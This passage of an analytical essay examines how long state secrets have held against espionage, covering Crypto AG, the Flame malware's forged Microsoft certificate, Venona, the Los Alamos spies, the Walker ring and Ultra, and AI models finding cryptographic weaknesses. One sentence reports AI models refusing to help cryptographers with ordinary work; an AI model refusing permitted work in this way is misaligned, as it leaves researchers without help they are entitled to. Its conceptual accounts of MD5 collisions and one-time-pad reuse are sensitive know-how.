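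In 1986 President Reagan cited intercepted messages as proof that Libya was behind the bombing of a West Berlin nightclub. Iran, which used the same supplier as Libya, grew suspicious of its own machines. In March 1992 it arrested Hans Bühler, one of the company's salesmen, and held him for nine months. He didn't know about the fraud, so he could tell his interrogators nothing about it. A payment of $1 million secured his release. He then took his own suspicions to journalists, and in 1995 *The Baltimore Sun* described the NSA's role in detail. Several governments, this time including Argentina, suspended or cancelled contracts after Bühler spoke out, but Iran resumed buying almost immediately.

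The customers probably carried on because they had neither proof nor a better choice. Few of them had cryptographers who could test a machine or design one, and another foreign supplier might have been just as compromised. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, but the CIA kept the business going until 2018. The deception worked for decades against governments that depended on imported machines, but never against Moscow or Beijing, so it is weak evidence about whether a secret can be kept from the most capable states.

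### Flame

In May 2012 researchers in Russia, Hungary and Iran announced that they had found Flame, a large espionage program, on computers in the Middle East. *The Washington Post* soon reported that the United States and Israel had developed it. Flame could spread through an office network by posing as a Microsoft update. Windows accepts an update only if it carries a digital signature that traces back to Microsoft, and Flame's makers had forged one.

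They did it by exploiting MD5, a hash function that reduces a file of any length to 128 bits. The signature covers only those 128 bits, so a signature on one file also fits any other file with the same hash. Finding two such files by luck would take about 2⁶⁴ attempts, but Chinese researchers demonstrated a much faster method in 2004. By 2008 other researchers could take two different certificates, add a few calculated blocks of data to each and make the hashes match. Microsoft still had a licensing service that signed certificates using MD5. Flame's makers got the service to sign a harmless certificate, then copied the signature to one that let them sign software as if they were Microsoft.

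Marc Stevens, of the Dutch research institute CWI, had helped develop the public version of this attack. He had also found a way to tell from a single file that someone had built it to collide with another, because the calculated blocks contain a recognisable pattern. He found such a pattern in Flame's certificate, but it matched no published attack. He and Max Fillinger later reconstructed much of the unknown method from this one example.

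Flame's makers did not have a large lead over public researchers, who already had their own way of doing the same thing. Using the method also exposed it, because a forger has to give the victim the forgery, while a codebreaker can read another country's messages without leaving a trace. The forged certificate dated from February 2010, and the method stayed hidden for little more than two years after that.

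### The origin of the NSA's elliptic curves

In October 2026 one of Anthropic's AI models solved a puzzle that the NSA had left in the 1990s about the origin of a set of elliptic curves. NIST, the successor to the bureau that adopted DES, published the curves in 2000, and much of the web's security depends on them. They are equations of the form y² = x³ − 3x + b, with arithmetic done modulo a large prime. The number *b* comes from hashing a 20-byte "seed". The NSA supplied the seeds "with no explanation or justification", according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026).

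Some people suspected a backdoor. If the NSA knew of a rare kind of weak curve, it could have tried seeds until one produced such a curve. Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who reportedly made the seeds, remembered hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" but had forgotten the exact words. He died in 2023, and amateur investigators were still looking for the sentence.

*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke. Claude solved it in less than 30 minutes. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) explains that the seeds came from drand48, a standard random number generator, which the NSA's program had started from the computer's clock. The program drew 20 bytes at a time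 until a draw produced an acceptable curve. For P-256, one of the most widely used curves, the clock read 1:52:34 a.m. UTC on 16 August 1997, and the 1,842nd draw succeeded. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer, had offered a reward for the answer and checked it by writing his own version of the program.

Once someone had guessed the generator, an ordinary computer could do the rest in hours. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and none of the published seeds needed more than 7,026 draws, so there were about 440 billion strings to check. People had spent years on the wrong search because they trusted Solinas's memory.

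The same numbers make a backdoor implausible. In 2017 two cryptographers described a way to plant a weak curve that would have required 2⁷⁰ possible seeds. Valsorda calculates that the NSA had only about 2³⁰, roughly a trillionth of that number, even if it could choose any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable curves. It is still unclear why the NSA published only about half of the valid seeds that its program produced.

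Nobody stole this secret, and the people who made the seeds seem to have lost it. Claude reconstructed it from numbers that had been public for 26 years.

### The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding

Anthropic had published its models' earlier attacks on ciphers. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) described one on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. On 30 November the company announced a theoretical attack on "post-quantum" ciphers, which cryptographers designed to resist future quantum computers. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

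On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies would not publish their findings. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so anyone could have found them. A model that found a weakness once could presumably find it again, so anyone who stole the model might also get the secret.

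The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but did not name the ciphers. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government has explained whether the weaknesses break those ciphers or only undermine some of the assumptions behind them.

Even so, outsiders have some idea where to look. The companies said the weakness was not in NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a post by Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, telling people to assume that the warning covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves. A foreign mathematician now knows that a weakness exists, roughly where it might be and that AI can find it. GCHQ's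 rivals had none of this information in 1973. But the companies and the NSA could hardly have persuaded people to replace their ciphers without giving a reason.

The US government also tried to slow the research itself. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) cites a 4 December *Financial Times* report that the NSA had asked AI companies to pause it and leave any further work to small teams cooperating with the agency. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an Axios report that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then paused the work.

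Grubbs, a cryptographer, accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but fears that restrictions would stifle academic research, as the NSA has tried to do at various times since the 1970s. AI models had already begun refusing to help some of his colleagues with ordinary work. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), had welcomed AI codebreaking as well timed because the world was choosing new ciphers and needed to test them. A pause reduces what a thief could take from the American companies, but as the companies noted, "American labs are not the only research labs", and a laboratory elsewhere could still find the same weaknesses.

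### How soon someone else might find them

Anthropic and OpenAI did not say that they had found the same weakness, and they withheld the exact dates. Suppose they did find the same one, within six months of each other. If a second group typically needed ten years to make such a discovery, and was equally likely to make it at any time, the chance of it doing so within six months would be only about 5 percent. If the typical wait were one year, the chance would be about 39 percent. The close timing would therefore be evidence for the shorter wait, by a factor of about eight.

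If the companies found different weaknesses, each may still be the only one that knows about its own. But leading models would then be finding enough flaws that a rival might not need either one.

The two companies are also not fully independent, since they hire from the same pool of researchers and build similar models. One might therefore follow the other much sooner than a laboratory abroad would. Even so, it now seems safer to assume that anyone's exclusive knowledge of a weakness that a leading AI model can find will last months rather than years. GCHQ and IBM kept their discoveries secret for years, but hardly anyone outside the intelligence agencies was working on ciphers then.

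Replacing a cipher takes much longer than a few months. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, but American and British authorities have set the start of 2031 as their goal, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). If the typical wait for another discovery were one year, the chance that nobody else would find the weakness in the four years until then would be less than 2 percent. That may not matter much if the weakness is slight. But the NSA warned on 2 December that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, and a new cipher can't protect the messages they already have.

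## Secrets believed safe that had already been penetrated

In 1939 the US Army began storing encrypted Soviet messages it could not yet read. At its request, American cable companies copied the telegrams between Moscow and Soviet offices in the United States. The Army's codebreakers thought the cipher was unbreakable and did not study the telegrams until February 1943, when a small team began work at Arlington Hall, the Army's codebreaking centre in Virginia. NSA's *Venona Story* (2019) describes the program, which was later code-named Venona and ran until 1980. The telegrams showed that Soviet spies had penetrated the atomic bomb project, but by the time the Americans learned this, Soviet spies had also penetrated Venona.

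### How the Americans read Soviet telegrams

A Soviet clerk replaced words and phrases with numbers from a codebook, then added random numbers from a one-time pad, a booklet that only the sender and the receiver had. The cipher is unbreakable if clerks use each page only once, but not if two clerks use the same page. With a page used once, any codebook number could have produced the number they sent, depending on the random number added.

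Suppose the codebook gives 2714 for one word and 5032 for another, and both clerks add the pad number 8465, digit by digit without carrying. They send 0179 and 3497. An eavesdropper who subtracts the first from the second, also without carrying, gets 3328. This is the same as the difference between the original code groups, because the pad number cancels out, much as the key does in differential cryptanalysis. The eavesdropper can then guess that one message contains a very common code group, use the difference to work out the corresponding group in the other message, and check whether it makes sense.

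The Soviet factory that made the KGB's one-time pads printed about 35,000 duplicate pages while the German army was advancing on Moscow, according to the Cryptologic Almanac's *VENONA*. It sent the copies to users who were far apart. Hatch (2022) notes that this kept the Soviets' own clerks from noticing the reuse. Gonzalez (2020) thinks the Soviets understood the risk but assumed an enemy would need too many people and too many years to exploit it.

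They were roughly right about the years. In October 1943 Richard Hallock, an archaeologist serving in the military, found signs that Soviet trade messages reused pad pages. A year later his colleagues realised that KGB messages included some of the pad's numbers unenciphered, which let them tell when two messages used the same page. The linguist Meredith Gardner then had to reconstruct a codebook that no American had seen. On 20 December 1946 he read a two-year-old message listing leading scientists working on the atomic bomb.

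According to NSA, the Americans could read 49 percent of the KGB messages sent from New York to Moscow in 1944, 15 percent of those from 1943 and 1.8 percent of those from 1942, when fewer duplicate pages were in use. Even so, the messages they could read exposed some of the Soviet Union's most valuable agents.

### Four spies at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project, the wartime American program to build the atomic bomb, designed the weapon at Los Alamos, New Mexico. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, had a reputation for strict security, but after the war he told Congress that his security staff had concentrated on preventing leaks and indiscretions, not on finding disloyal employees. Groves also wanted to hide the project's cost from Congress, and the FBI and Army intelligence, which shared the job of catching spies, were hostile to each other. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*,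 an essay on what the case implies for AI, adds that many of the best scientists sympathised with the Soviet Union, so Groves could not have excluded them all without losing talent he needed.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come with the British team, did the most damage. He had helped develop the implosion bomb, which uses explosives to squeeze a plutonium core until a chain reaction starts. Compartmentation did little to stop him, as it had done little to stop Cairncross at Bletchley. The FBI identified him from decrypted messages on 25 August 1949. Four days later the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a copy of the American one.

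Fewer than one in a thousand Manhattan Project employees spied for the Soviet Union, but *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reports that they passed on about 10,000 pages. Two spies separately passed on the implosion design, which helped convince Soviet scientists that the FBI had not planted it. The design was especially useful because the Americans and British had tried to buy up the world's high-grade uranium ore. The Soviet Union could use its poorer ore to make plutonium for an implosion bomb, whereas a simpler uranium bomb would have taken longer.

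The essay quotes the historian David Holloway's estimate that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that the stolen papers saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked everything so laboriously. The essay replies that checking a design should be easier than inventing one, which seems right, so the theft probably saved two or three years. The US government also helped by publishing the Smyth Report, an official account of the project, days after bombing Hiroshima. Soviet engineers used it as a general guide.

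Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, offered his services to the Soviets in 1944. American investigators had identified him from the Venona decrypts by 1951, but he admitted nothing when they questioned him. The government would not reveal Venona in court and had no other way to convict him, so he went free. His name became public only when the NSA released the first decrypts in 1995. David Greenglass, who gave the Soviets part of a bomb's triggering mechanism, was easier to catch. After Fuchs confessed in early 1950, the FBI found the courier who had collected his papers, and the courier led agents to Greenglass that June.

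The fourth spy was Oscar Seborer, an Army engineer who worked on the circuits that fired the bomb's detonators. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) reconstructs how the FBI found him. In 1949 his commander at a Navy laboratory recommended removing him as a security risk because of his communist associations, but a review board disagreed. No loyalty check on him found any sign of espionage. In July 1951 he sailed for Europe with his brother Stuart, his brother's wife and her mother, and the four eventually disappeared into East Germany.

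The FBI learned what Oscar Seborer had done only through Jack Childs, its informant in the American Communist Party. Childs first heard the name Seborer in November 1954, when a party lawyer was trying to find out what had become of the family. A year later the lawyer wrote on a slip of paper that Oscar had "handed over to them the formula for the 'A' bomb", then burned the slip. The FBI could not question people freely about the Seborers, because the lawyer might have worked out who had talked. The story stayed in the FBI's files until 2011, when the bureau released a few dozen relevant pages among tens of thousands of others. Klehr and Haynes published the story in 2019, four years after Seborer died in Moscow.

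It is unclear how much Seborer gave away. According to a 1947 KGB message, the group he belonged to had hardly been used, although he may have reported earlier to Soviet military intelligence. The New York Times suggested in 2020 that he probably knew more than the other three spies. Carr (2020), the laboratory's historian, rejects this in *The Story of Oscar Seborer, Atomic Spy*, based on the laboratory's classified records. He thinks Seborer knew the firing circuit well but had only a limited view of the project, and that Fuchs knew far more.

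Between 1950 and 1995, only two Soviet spies at Los Alamos were publicly known. A third became known in 1995 and a fourth in 2019. Soviet sources were not always helpful. In the early 1990s, former KGB officers published memoirs about an unknown spy called Perseus, but Klehr and Haynes think Perseus was invented to protect Hall, who was still alive.

### How Moscow learned about Venona

When Gardner broke the message about the atomic scientists, William Weisband was looking over his shoulder. Weisband, a native Russian speaker who helped Arlington Hall's Russian section with translations, had reportedly worked for the KGB since 1934. In Los Angeles in 1941, he had identified himself to an agent in the aircraft industry with the other half of a torn photograph of Shirley Temple.

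NSA (1995) reconstructed his career in a secret internal history. He arrived at Arlington Hall in the autumn of 1944 without the usual security check, because a colonel who knew him from the Mediterranean vouched for him. Colleagues found him friendly and a little nosy. He asked a secretary to show him anything interesting that crossed her desk, and he asked for explanations after briefings on which Soviet ciphers the section had broken. Nobody tracked documents closely, so he could have taken them home overnight.

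By then the Americans were also reading ciphers used by the Soviet armed forces, police and industry. During 1948 the Soviets stopped using these systems one after another. *The SIGINT Background* (Hatch and Benson, 2000) calls this "perhaps the most significant intelligence loss in U.S. history". The Army's codebreaking agency concluded that the Soviets had noticed the weaknesses on their own, and a Navy study that October found no clear evidence of a leak either. Some senior officials still suspected a spy, but the official investigators, like the Germans who investigated Enigma, settled on an innocent explanation.

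Venona decrypts helped the FBI identify Weisband in April 1950. They had led the FBI to another Soviet agent, who led it to the man with the photograph, who picked out Weisband. Weisband never confessed, and the government never charged him with espionage, though he served a year in prison for contempt of a grand jury. The head of the Russian section later said that the codebreakers were just as happy that he hadn't talked, since a trial would have exposed their work. The FBI did not interview Gardner and several others who could have described what Weisband had seen. Ten years later, the NSA's own security officials discovered that they had never heard the most detailed evidence against him.

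It is not certain what Weisband told Moscow. Hatch and Benson state flatly that he revealed how far the Americans had got into Soviet ciphers. NSA's internal history concludes only that he and Kim Philby "presumably" passed on what they knew about Venona, and that nobody can tie any particular cipher change to Weisband with certainty. But given his access and the timing of the changes, he was probably responsible for at least some of them.

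Philby had access to Venona through his job as MI6's liaison officer in Washington, which he began in October 1949. He received summaries of the translations and occasionally visited Arlington Hall, so he could have told Moscow which agents the Americans were close to identifying. The CIA got its first official briefing on Venona in 1953, more than six years after Weisband had watched the breakthrough.

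Once the KGB learned of Venona, it could warn its agents and stop reusing pad pages, but Arlington Hall already had the old telegrams and kept working on them.

### The Walker ring

German investigators had often wrongly suspected that a traitor was selling the daily keys to Enigma, but the US Navy later did have such a traitor. John Walker was a communications specialist at the headquarters of the Atlantic submarine force in Norfolk, Virginia. Short of money, he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington late in 1967 with a key list, the table of settings for one of the Navy's cipher machines.

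As with Enigma, anyone who had the right machine and the day's settings could read the messages. Walker sold key lists for several types of machine, along with technical manuals. In January 1968 North Korea captured the American intelligence ship *Pueblo* with cipher machines on board, and Soviet specialists probably examined them. The machines seem to have been well designed, but Soviet codebreakers didn't need to find a flaw because they had the keys.

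Each key list covered a limited period, so Walker had to keep stealing. Before he retired from the Navy in 1976, he recruited a friend, Jerry Whitworth, who also handled secret communications. He later brought in his brother, who worked for a defence contractor, and his son, a sailor on an aircraft carrier. With the stolen keys, the Soviets could follow the operations of American ships and submarines. Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1985, said the Soviets had deciphered more than a million messages. The figure comes from one defector, but it is plausible for a navy's traffic over so many years.

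Walker was caught because his former wife, Barbara, reported him to the FBI in November 1984, not because of a security check or a suspicious Soviet move at sea. She had known about the spying for years. Earlier in 1984, Whitworth had written to the FBI anonymously to offer information in return for immunity, but agents could not identify him. In May 1985 the FBI followed Walker to the Maryland countryside, where he left a bag of secret documents for the Soviets, and arrested him a few hours later. If Barbara Walker had not reported him, the ring might have continued for years.

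### The Berlin tunnel

In the mid-1950s the CIA and MI6 dug a tunnel about 450 metres long from West Berlin into the Soviet sector to tap cables that carried Soviet military telephone calls and telegrams. George Blake, an MI6 officer who secretly worked for the KGB, attended a planning meeting in London and had told his controller about the tunnel by early 1954, months before digging began.

The KGB let the digging go ahead because few people knew about the plan, and stopping it would have cast suspicion on Blake. The taps ran from May 1955 to April 1956. Soviet and East German troops then dug down to the cables, supposedly to repair damage from heavy rain, and found the tunnel. The CIA and MI6 believed the discovery was an accident until 1961, when a Polish defector's information led to Blake and he confessed.

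The KGB seems not to have warned the Soviet military commanders whose lines the tunnel tapped. It accepted a serious leak to keep a valuable spy. The CIA later judged that most of what it had recorded was genuine, and this steady flow of real information gave the tunnel's owners good reason to think, for eleven months, that their secret was safe.

### What ten quiet years can show

The table gives the approximate time that each owner took to learn of the breach.

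| Secret | Who got it | Breach began | Owner found out | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet telegrams | Arlington Hall | 1943 | probably by 1948 | up to 5 |
| Atomic bomb | Fuchs | 1944 | 1949 | 5 |
| Atomic bomb | Hall | 1944 | by 1951 | up to 7 |
| Atomic bomb | Greenglass | 1945 | 1950 | 5 |
| Atomic bomb | Seborer | 1945 or earlier | 1955 | about 10 |
| Venona | Weisband | 1945 | 1950 | 5 |
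| US Navy messages | Walker | 1967 | 1984 | 17 |
| Berlin tunnel | Blake | 1954 | 1961 | 7 |

Only the Walker ring stayed hidden for much more than ten years (though Britain didn't get a confession from Cairncross for more than twenty). The table includes only breaches that somebody eventually discovered, so it doesn't show that a secret is probably safe after ten years with no sign of a breach. If a spy was never caught and no archive or defector has named him, the secret he stole may now be counted among those that were kept.

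Ten years without a detected breach is only weak evidence that a secret is safe. Suppose, for example, that 100 secrets each have an even chance of a breach at the start, and that 60 percent of breaches go undetected for ten years. Fifty secrets are breached, and the owners discover 20 of these breaches within the decade. The other 80 owners notice nothing, although 30 of them have lost their secret. For an owner who has detected nothing, the chance of a breach has therefore fallen only from 50 percent to 37.5 percent.

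The result depends on the 60 percent figure, which is invented. In the table, one breach in eight stayed hidden for clearly more than ten years. At that rate, ten years without discovering a breach would lower the chance that one had occurred to about 11 percent. But the table's rate must be too low, because it leaves out breaches that are still undiscovered.

Venona offers a better clue because its evidence came from the spies' own side. In June 1950 Robert Lamphere, the FBI agent who worked with Gardner, listed the cover names that had appeared in the KGB's messages, most of which were from 1944 and 1945. By the count in NSA's internal history, he had identified 64 of them, at least tentatively, and had no identification for 206. About three-quarters of the people behind the cover names were therefore still unknown five or six years later, even though the FBI had the messages and was looking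 for them. Not all of the 206 were spies, and several spies may have given away the same secret, so this share doesn't measure undetected breaches. But it does make 60 percent seem more plausible. If the calculation used 76 percent, the chance of a breach after ten quiet years would be about 43 percent.

The initial chance of a breach matters just as much. If it was only 10 percent, ten quiet years reduce it to about 6 percent, assuming 60 percent of breaches stay hidden that long. An owner with good reasons to trust the protection can stay fairly confident, but the silence adds little to that confidence.

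Theft of information is easy to miss because the owner still has the original. When William Kampiles sold a copy of the KH-11 manual, the CIA still had its other copies. The thief also has good reason to hide the theft, as the KGB did in Berlin.

The adversary's own records are much better evidence that a secret held than the absence of a breach reported by its owner. Historians could check Ultra's secrecy against captured German files, but nobody has searched Soviet archives as thoroughly for Corona, stealth or differential cryptanalysis. Outsiders have seen some Soviet records, which have tended to reveal more breaches. The decrypts exposed Hall. Notes that a former KGB officer took from its archives, made public in 2009, mentioned a source at Los Alamos whom American investigators could not have named from the decrypts. Klehr and Haynes identify that source as Seborer.

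Undetected breaches make secrecy look more successful than it is, but undisclosed secrets have the opposite effect. Outsiders can't count a secret as a success if they don't know it exists, while failures are more likely to become public through trials, defectors and scandals. GCHQ's work on public-key cryptography counts as a kept secret only because the agency acknowledged it in 1997. Some agencies may have protected other discoveries for fifty years and never mentioned them. Nobody can measure either effect, so there is no reason to assume that they cancel out.

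## What protected the secrets that lasted

No safeguard was present in every secret that lasted, and some secrets that failed had the same safeguards. In the table, "years held" means the time until the adversary in that row learned the secret.

| Case | What stayed secret | What got out | Kept from | Years held | People who knew | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra | That Britain was reading Enigma, and how | That Poland had read it before the war | Germany | 5 | Thousands | Germany surrendered |
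| Ultra | Probably how the bombes worked | That Britain was reading German ciphers | Soviet Union | 2 or 3 | Thousands | Cairncross and other agents |
| Corona | What the cameras could make out | What the satellites were for | Soviet Union | Unknown (35 from the public) | Hundreds, few of them fully | US released the pictures |
| Stealth aircraft | Materials and manufacturing skill | That the US was working on it, then the general technology | Soviet Union | Existence under 1, manufacturing probably over 10 | Thousands | US announcements, later a wreck |
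| Differential cryptanalysis | The method | That DES used classified design principles | Academics (Soviet knowledge unknown) | 16 | About ten at IBM, plus some at the NSA | Academics rediscovered it |
| Public-key cryptography | That it was possible, and how to do it | Nothing known | Academics (Soviet knowledge unknown) | About 6 for the idea, 2 to 4 for the methods | Three inventors and some colleagues | Academics rediscovered it |
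| Crypto AG | Who owned it, and the flaws in its machines | Suspicions of Western links | Customers such as Iran | Decades | A few staff and the agencies | Press reports |
| Atomic bomb | Little of importance | The implosion design | Soviet Union | About 1 | Few knew the whole design | Fuchs and Hall |
| Venona | Little of importance | That the US was reading Soviet messages | Soviet Union | About 2 | A small team at first | Weisband |
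| US Navy keys | Nothing | The keys themselves | Soviet Union | None from 1967 to 1985 | Staff who handled keys | The FBI arrested Walker |

### Few people and closed compartments

The history of differential cryptanalysis is the best argument for telling very few people a secret. Corona's founders also wanted few people to know. *Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) quotes Eisenhower's wish that "only a handful of people" should know about the project, which he apparently approved in a note on the back of an envelope. The paper argues that an agency that wants to keep secrets from foreign states must also keep them from its own staff, because a colleague may be a foreign spy or may leak a mass of documents without understanding the harm.

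Corona's small circle also helped its developers get around the Secretary of the Air Force, Donald Quarles. He had refused to let them build even a mock-up of the satellite without his approval, so they planned to move the work to the CIA. The owners of a secret may therefore limit who knows it because they fear opponents in their own government. A small circle also doesn't protect a secret if one of its members is a spy. George Blake, who was spying for the Soviet Union, was one of the few people who knew about the Berlin tunnel.

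Compartmentation worked best when Germany questioned the captured Poles, who knew that their bureau had read Enigma but not how. Bletchley Park was similarly divided, into 47 fairly autonomous sections (Lamont 2012, *From Bletchley Park to NICE*). Many or most of the staff knew nothing about the breaking of Enigma. Compartmentation could work well even with a senior man. Winterbotham had supervised the delivery of Ultra to commanders, but the account he published thirty years later was hopelessly confused about how far the codebreakers had succeeded, according to a review of his book released by the CIA.

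The Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs is the main evidence against relying on compartmentation. His job at Los Alamos required him to understand the implosion bomb, so the rules that kept the design from other people allowed him to see it.

### What the adversary believed

German faith in Enigma protected both Ultra and Allied ciphers. Ratcliff found that the Germans also believed advanced Allied machines such as the American Sigaba were unbreakable, so they put little effort into trying to break them, according to Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security*. They had captured several British Typex cipher machines at Dunkirk, but without the rotors. After the war, Meyer writes, German cryptanalysts excused their failure against Typex by saying that Enigma was unbreakable.

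Meyer thinks a service generally adopts a completely new cipher system only after a shock. The British Army changed all its systems in 1942 after capturing a German listening unit in North Africa. The Americans gave their military attaché in Cairo a cipher machine after discovering that Rommel had been getting the contents of the attaché's messages. Germany had many clues that Enigma had been broken, but it never captured a British unit with decrypts in its files.

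The Soviets similarly believed, mistakenly, that their one-time pads were secure, but this protected Venona only until Weisband could tell them the truth. An adversary's mistake is a good defence as long as the adversary has no spy inside to correct it. An adversary that doesn't know a secret exists, as with GCHQ's public-key cryptography, has no reason to send a spy. But academics reached the same idea within about six years, because they wanted to solve the same problem and didn't need to know that GCHQ had solved it.

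### Careful use, weak fences

Britain's use of Ultra in the Mediterranean was the most disciplined, since an aircraft or submarine had to sight each supply ship before an attack. The United States went against the purpose of such rules when it shot down Yamamoto, yet the Japanese Navy kept its basic code system. Careful use probably lowered the risk of exposure, but a secret's survival doesn't prove that its owners were careful.

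Physical isolation helped hide the stealth aircraft. Tacit Blue flew from a remote desert base, and the public learned of it only 11 years after its last flight. But Los Alamos was also remote, and at least four Soviet spies worked there.

Bletchley Park was neither remote nor well guarded. *Security at Bletchley Park* (siginthistorian, 2022) describes a wire fence that was unlit and unpatrolled at night. In an exercise early in 1943, Home Guard volunteers playing the attackers removed a section of the fence with a spanner and surprised the defenders from behind. Staff waved their passes at the guards, or handed them back through the fence to colleagues who had forgotten theirs. Many of the cupboards for secret papers opened wide enough to fit a hand inside even when locked.

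Bletchley relied more on training. Henry Hayward, who took charge of security in 1942, lectured each batch of recruits a few days after they arrived. He had three versions of the talk, depending on how much the audience needed to know, and he gave people answers to the ordinary questions that friends and parents would ask. Now and then he had censors spend about a week reading all the letters entering or leaving the area. They found some indiscretions but no serious breach.

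Hayward was trying to prevent careless talk, and he succeeded. But his methods couldn't catch someone like Cairncross, who was at Bletchley in the same months and gave his information to a Soviet officer in person. A week of letters with no leaks in them therefore couldn't show that Bletchley had no spies.

### Skill, time and luck

Tacit knowledge protected stealth technology the most, because a thief with the drawings would still have had to learn how to make the panels and coatings. It protected the atomic bomb much less. Soviet scientists had to check the stolen design and build the industry to use it, but they had the talent to do both. It didn't protect the US Navy's encryption keys at all, because the Soviets could use a key list as soon as they had it.

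A secret is also easier to keep if it has to last only a short time. Ultra had to stay hidden from Germany only until the surrender, which came barely soon enough, because by then the Germans had found a practical attack on Enigma and nearly finished making thousands of improved rotors. Ultra also reduced the time it had to stay secret by shortening the war. In his 1993 talk, Hinsley estimated that it did so by at least two years. That estimate rests on a long chain of suppositions about campaigns that never happened, but even one more year of war might have given Germany time to introduce the new rotors.

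Corona's managers also had modest hopes for secrecy. A top-secret report of March 1959 expressed cautious optimism that the project could stay hidden into 1960 and advised officials to keep checking whether the cover still worked, according to the Eisenhower Foundation's *U.S. Officials Evaluate Secrecy and Cover Stories for Project CORONA Reconnaissance Satellites*.

Changing a secret often may not protect it if the enemy can keep getting the new version. Each list of Navy keys soon expired, but John Walker and his friends kept supplying new ones. The Germans had made a similar mistake with Enigma. They expected the enemy to capture machines and keys occasionally, but thought the damage would be local and brief. Enigma keys changed at midnight, but Hinsley recalled that Bletchley usually had the most important ones by breakfast.

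Luck also helped protect Ultra. Meyer describes how members of the Polish cipher bureau fled Warsaw as a group into German-occupied Czechoslovakia, carrying secret papers, including decrypts, that made it hard to pass as refugees. The Germans caught them, and Meyer thinks a few more interrogations could have changed the outcome.

Crypto AG's customers had good reason for alarm in 1982, 1986, 1992 and 1995. The operation survived each scare, probably because most customers had no better machine to buy and so were less likely to leave. Luck is a poor explanation, because if each scare had had an even chance of ending the operation, it would have survived all four only one time in 16.

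### Existence leaked more often than method

The Soviet Union knew of American stealth research within a year, and East German radio described the Corona satellite's purpose two days after the first launch. It was much harder to discover how workers shaped the aircraft and what the satellite's cameras could make out. Outsiders can often tell that a program exists because satellites have to fly and contractors have to hire, but they usually need a document, a sample or a well-placed person to learn how the technology works.

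Some owners also reveal on purpose that a secret exists. The 1959 report on Corona proposed admitting that Discoverer contributed to Sentry, the reconnaissance satellite the public already knew about, while hiding that Corona was taking pictures itself. The United States later revealed the F-117 and the B-2 partly to influence the Soviet Union, which War on the Rocks considers a success. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* uses both aircraft as case studies of how a government can gain by revealing a weapon. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal* finds that states are more likely to reveal a weapon when they doubt that the adversary can develop countermeasures. These deliberate disclosures make the existence of a secret look harder to protect than it is.

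There are exceptions in both directions. Ultra's existence stayed secret from Germany, although thousands of people could have revealed it. The Soviets learned both the KH-11's purpose and its performance from one manual.

### How much the number of people mattered

Hinsley's figures show Bletchley's organisation growing from about 120 people in 1939 to about 7,000 at the beginning of 1944, and Bletchley Park puts it at nearly 9,000 by 1945. Germany grew more suspicious of Enigma over those years, and Meyer thinks gossip may have been part of the reason. But Germany never established that Britain was reading the cipher. Walker, by contrast, first sold the Navy's keys without an accomplice.

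The number of people still matters. Fewer than one in a thousand Manhattan Project employees spied for the Soviet Union. If the rate were one in a thousand and everyone decided independently, a team of ten, like IBM's, would have a 1 percent chance of including a spy. Corona's roughly 550 industrial workers would have a 42 percent chance, and 10,000 people at Bletchley would almost certainly include one.

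Bletchley had a Soviet spy but no known German one. How many insiders spy depends partly on which state is recruiting. In the 1930s and 1940s many educated people in Britain and America sympathised with the Soviet Union, while very few of the people Bletchley hired would have wanted to help Hitler. The damage a spy does depends on what the spy has access to. An IBM cryptographer could have given away the whole secret in a conversation, but many of the people at Bletchley could have revealed little more than that they worked there.

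### One secret, two adversaries

Britain ran a listening station near Murmansk, in northern Russia, to pick up German signals that were hard to hear from Scotland. To hide Ultra from the Soviets, Britain told them the station was useful because patterns in the radio traffic showed how the Germans were reacting to convoys. Hinsley said the Soviets once locked up the staff as suspected spies. Cairncross and other agents made precautions like this cover story pointless, but the British didn't know that.

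Ultra was thus safe from the state it was aimed at but known to an ally. Iran trusted Crypto AG's rigged machines, but Moscow and Beijing refused to buy them. The KGB knew about Venona years before the CIA was officially briefed. Saying that a secret was "kept" therefore means little without naming the state that failed to get it. The exceptions are secrets that researchers rediscovered and published, such as differential cryptanalysis, because publication made them available to every state at once.

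### Which cases count as counterexamples

A case refutes the claim that a determined state can steal any secret only if a capable state tried to steal the secret and failed for a set period. None of the four usual examples clearly meets that test.

Ultra comes close to being a secret that withstood state espionage, but only against Germany, which made little sustained effort to spy on the codebreakers. The Soviet Union obtained Ultra intelligence through spies it recruited with access. On balance, Ultra supports the claim about theft more than it refutes it.

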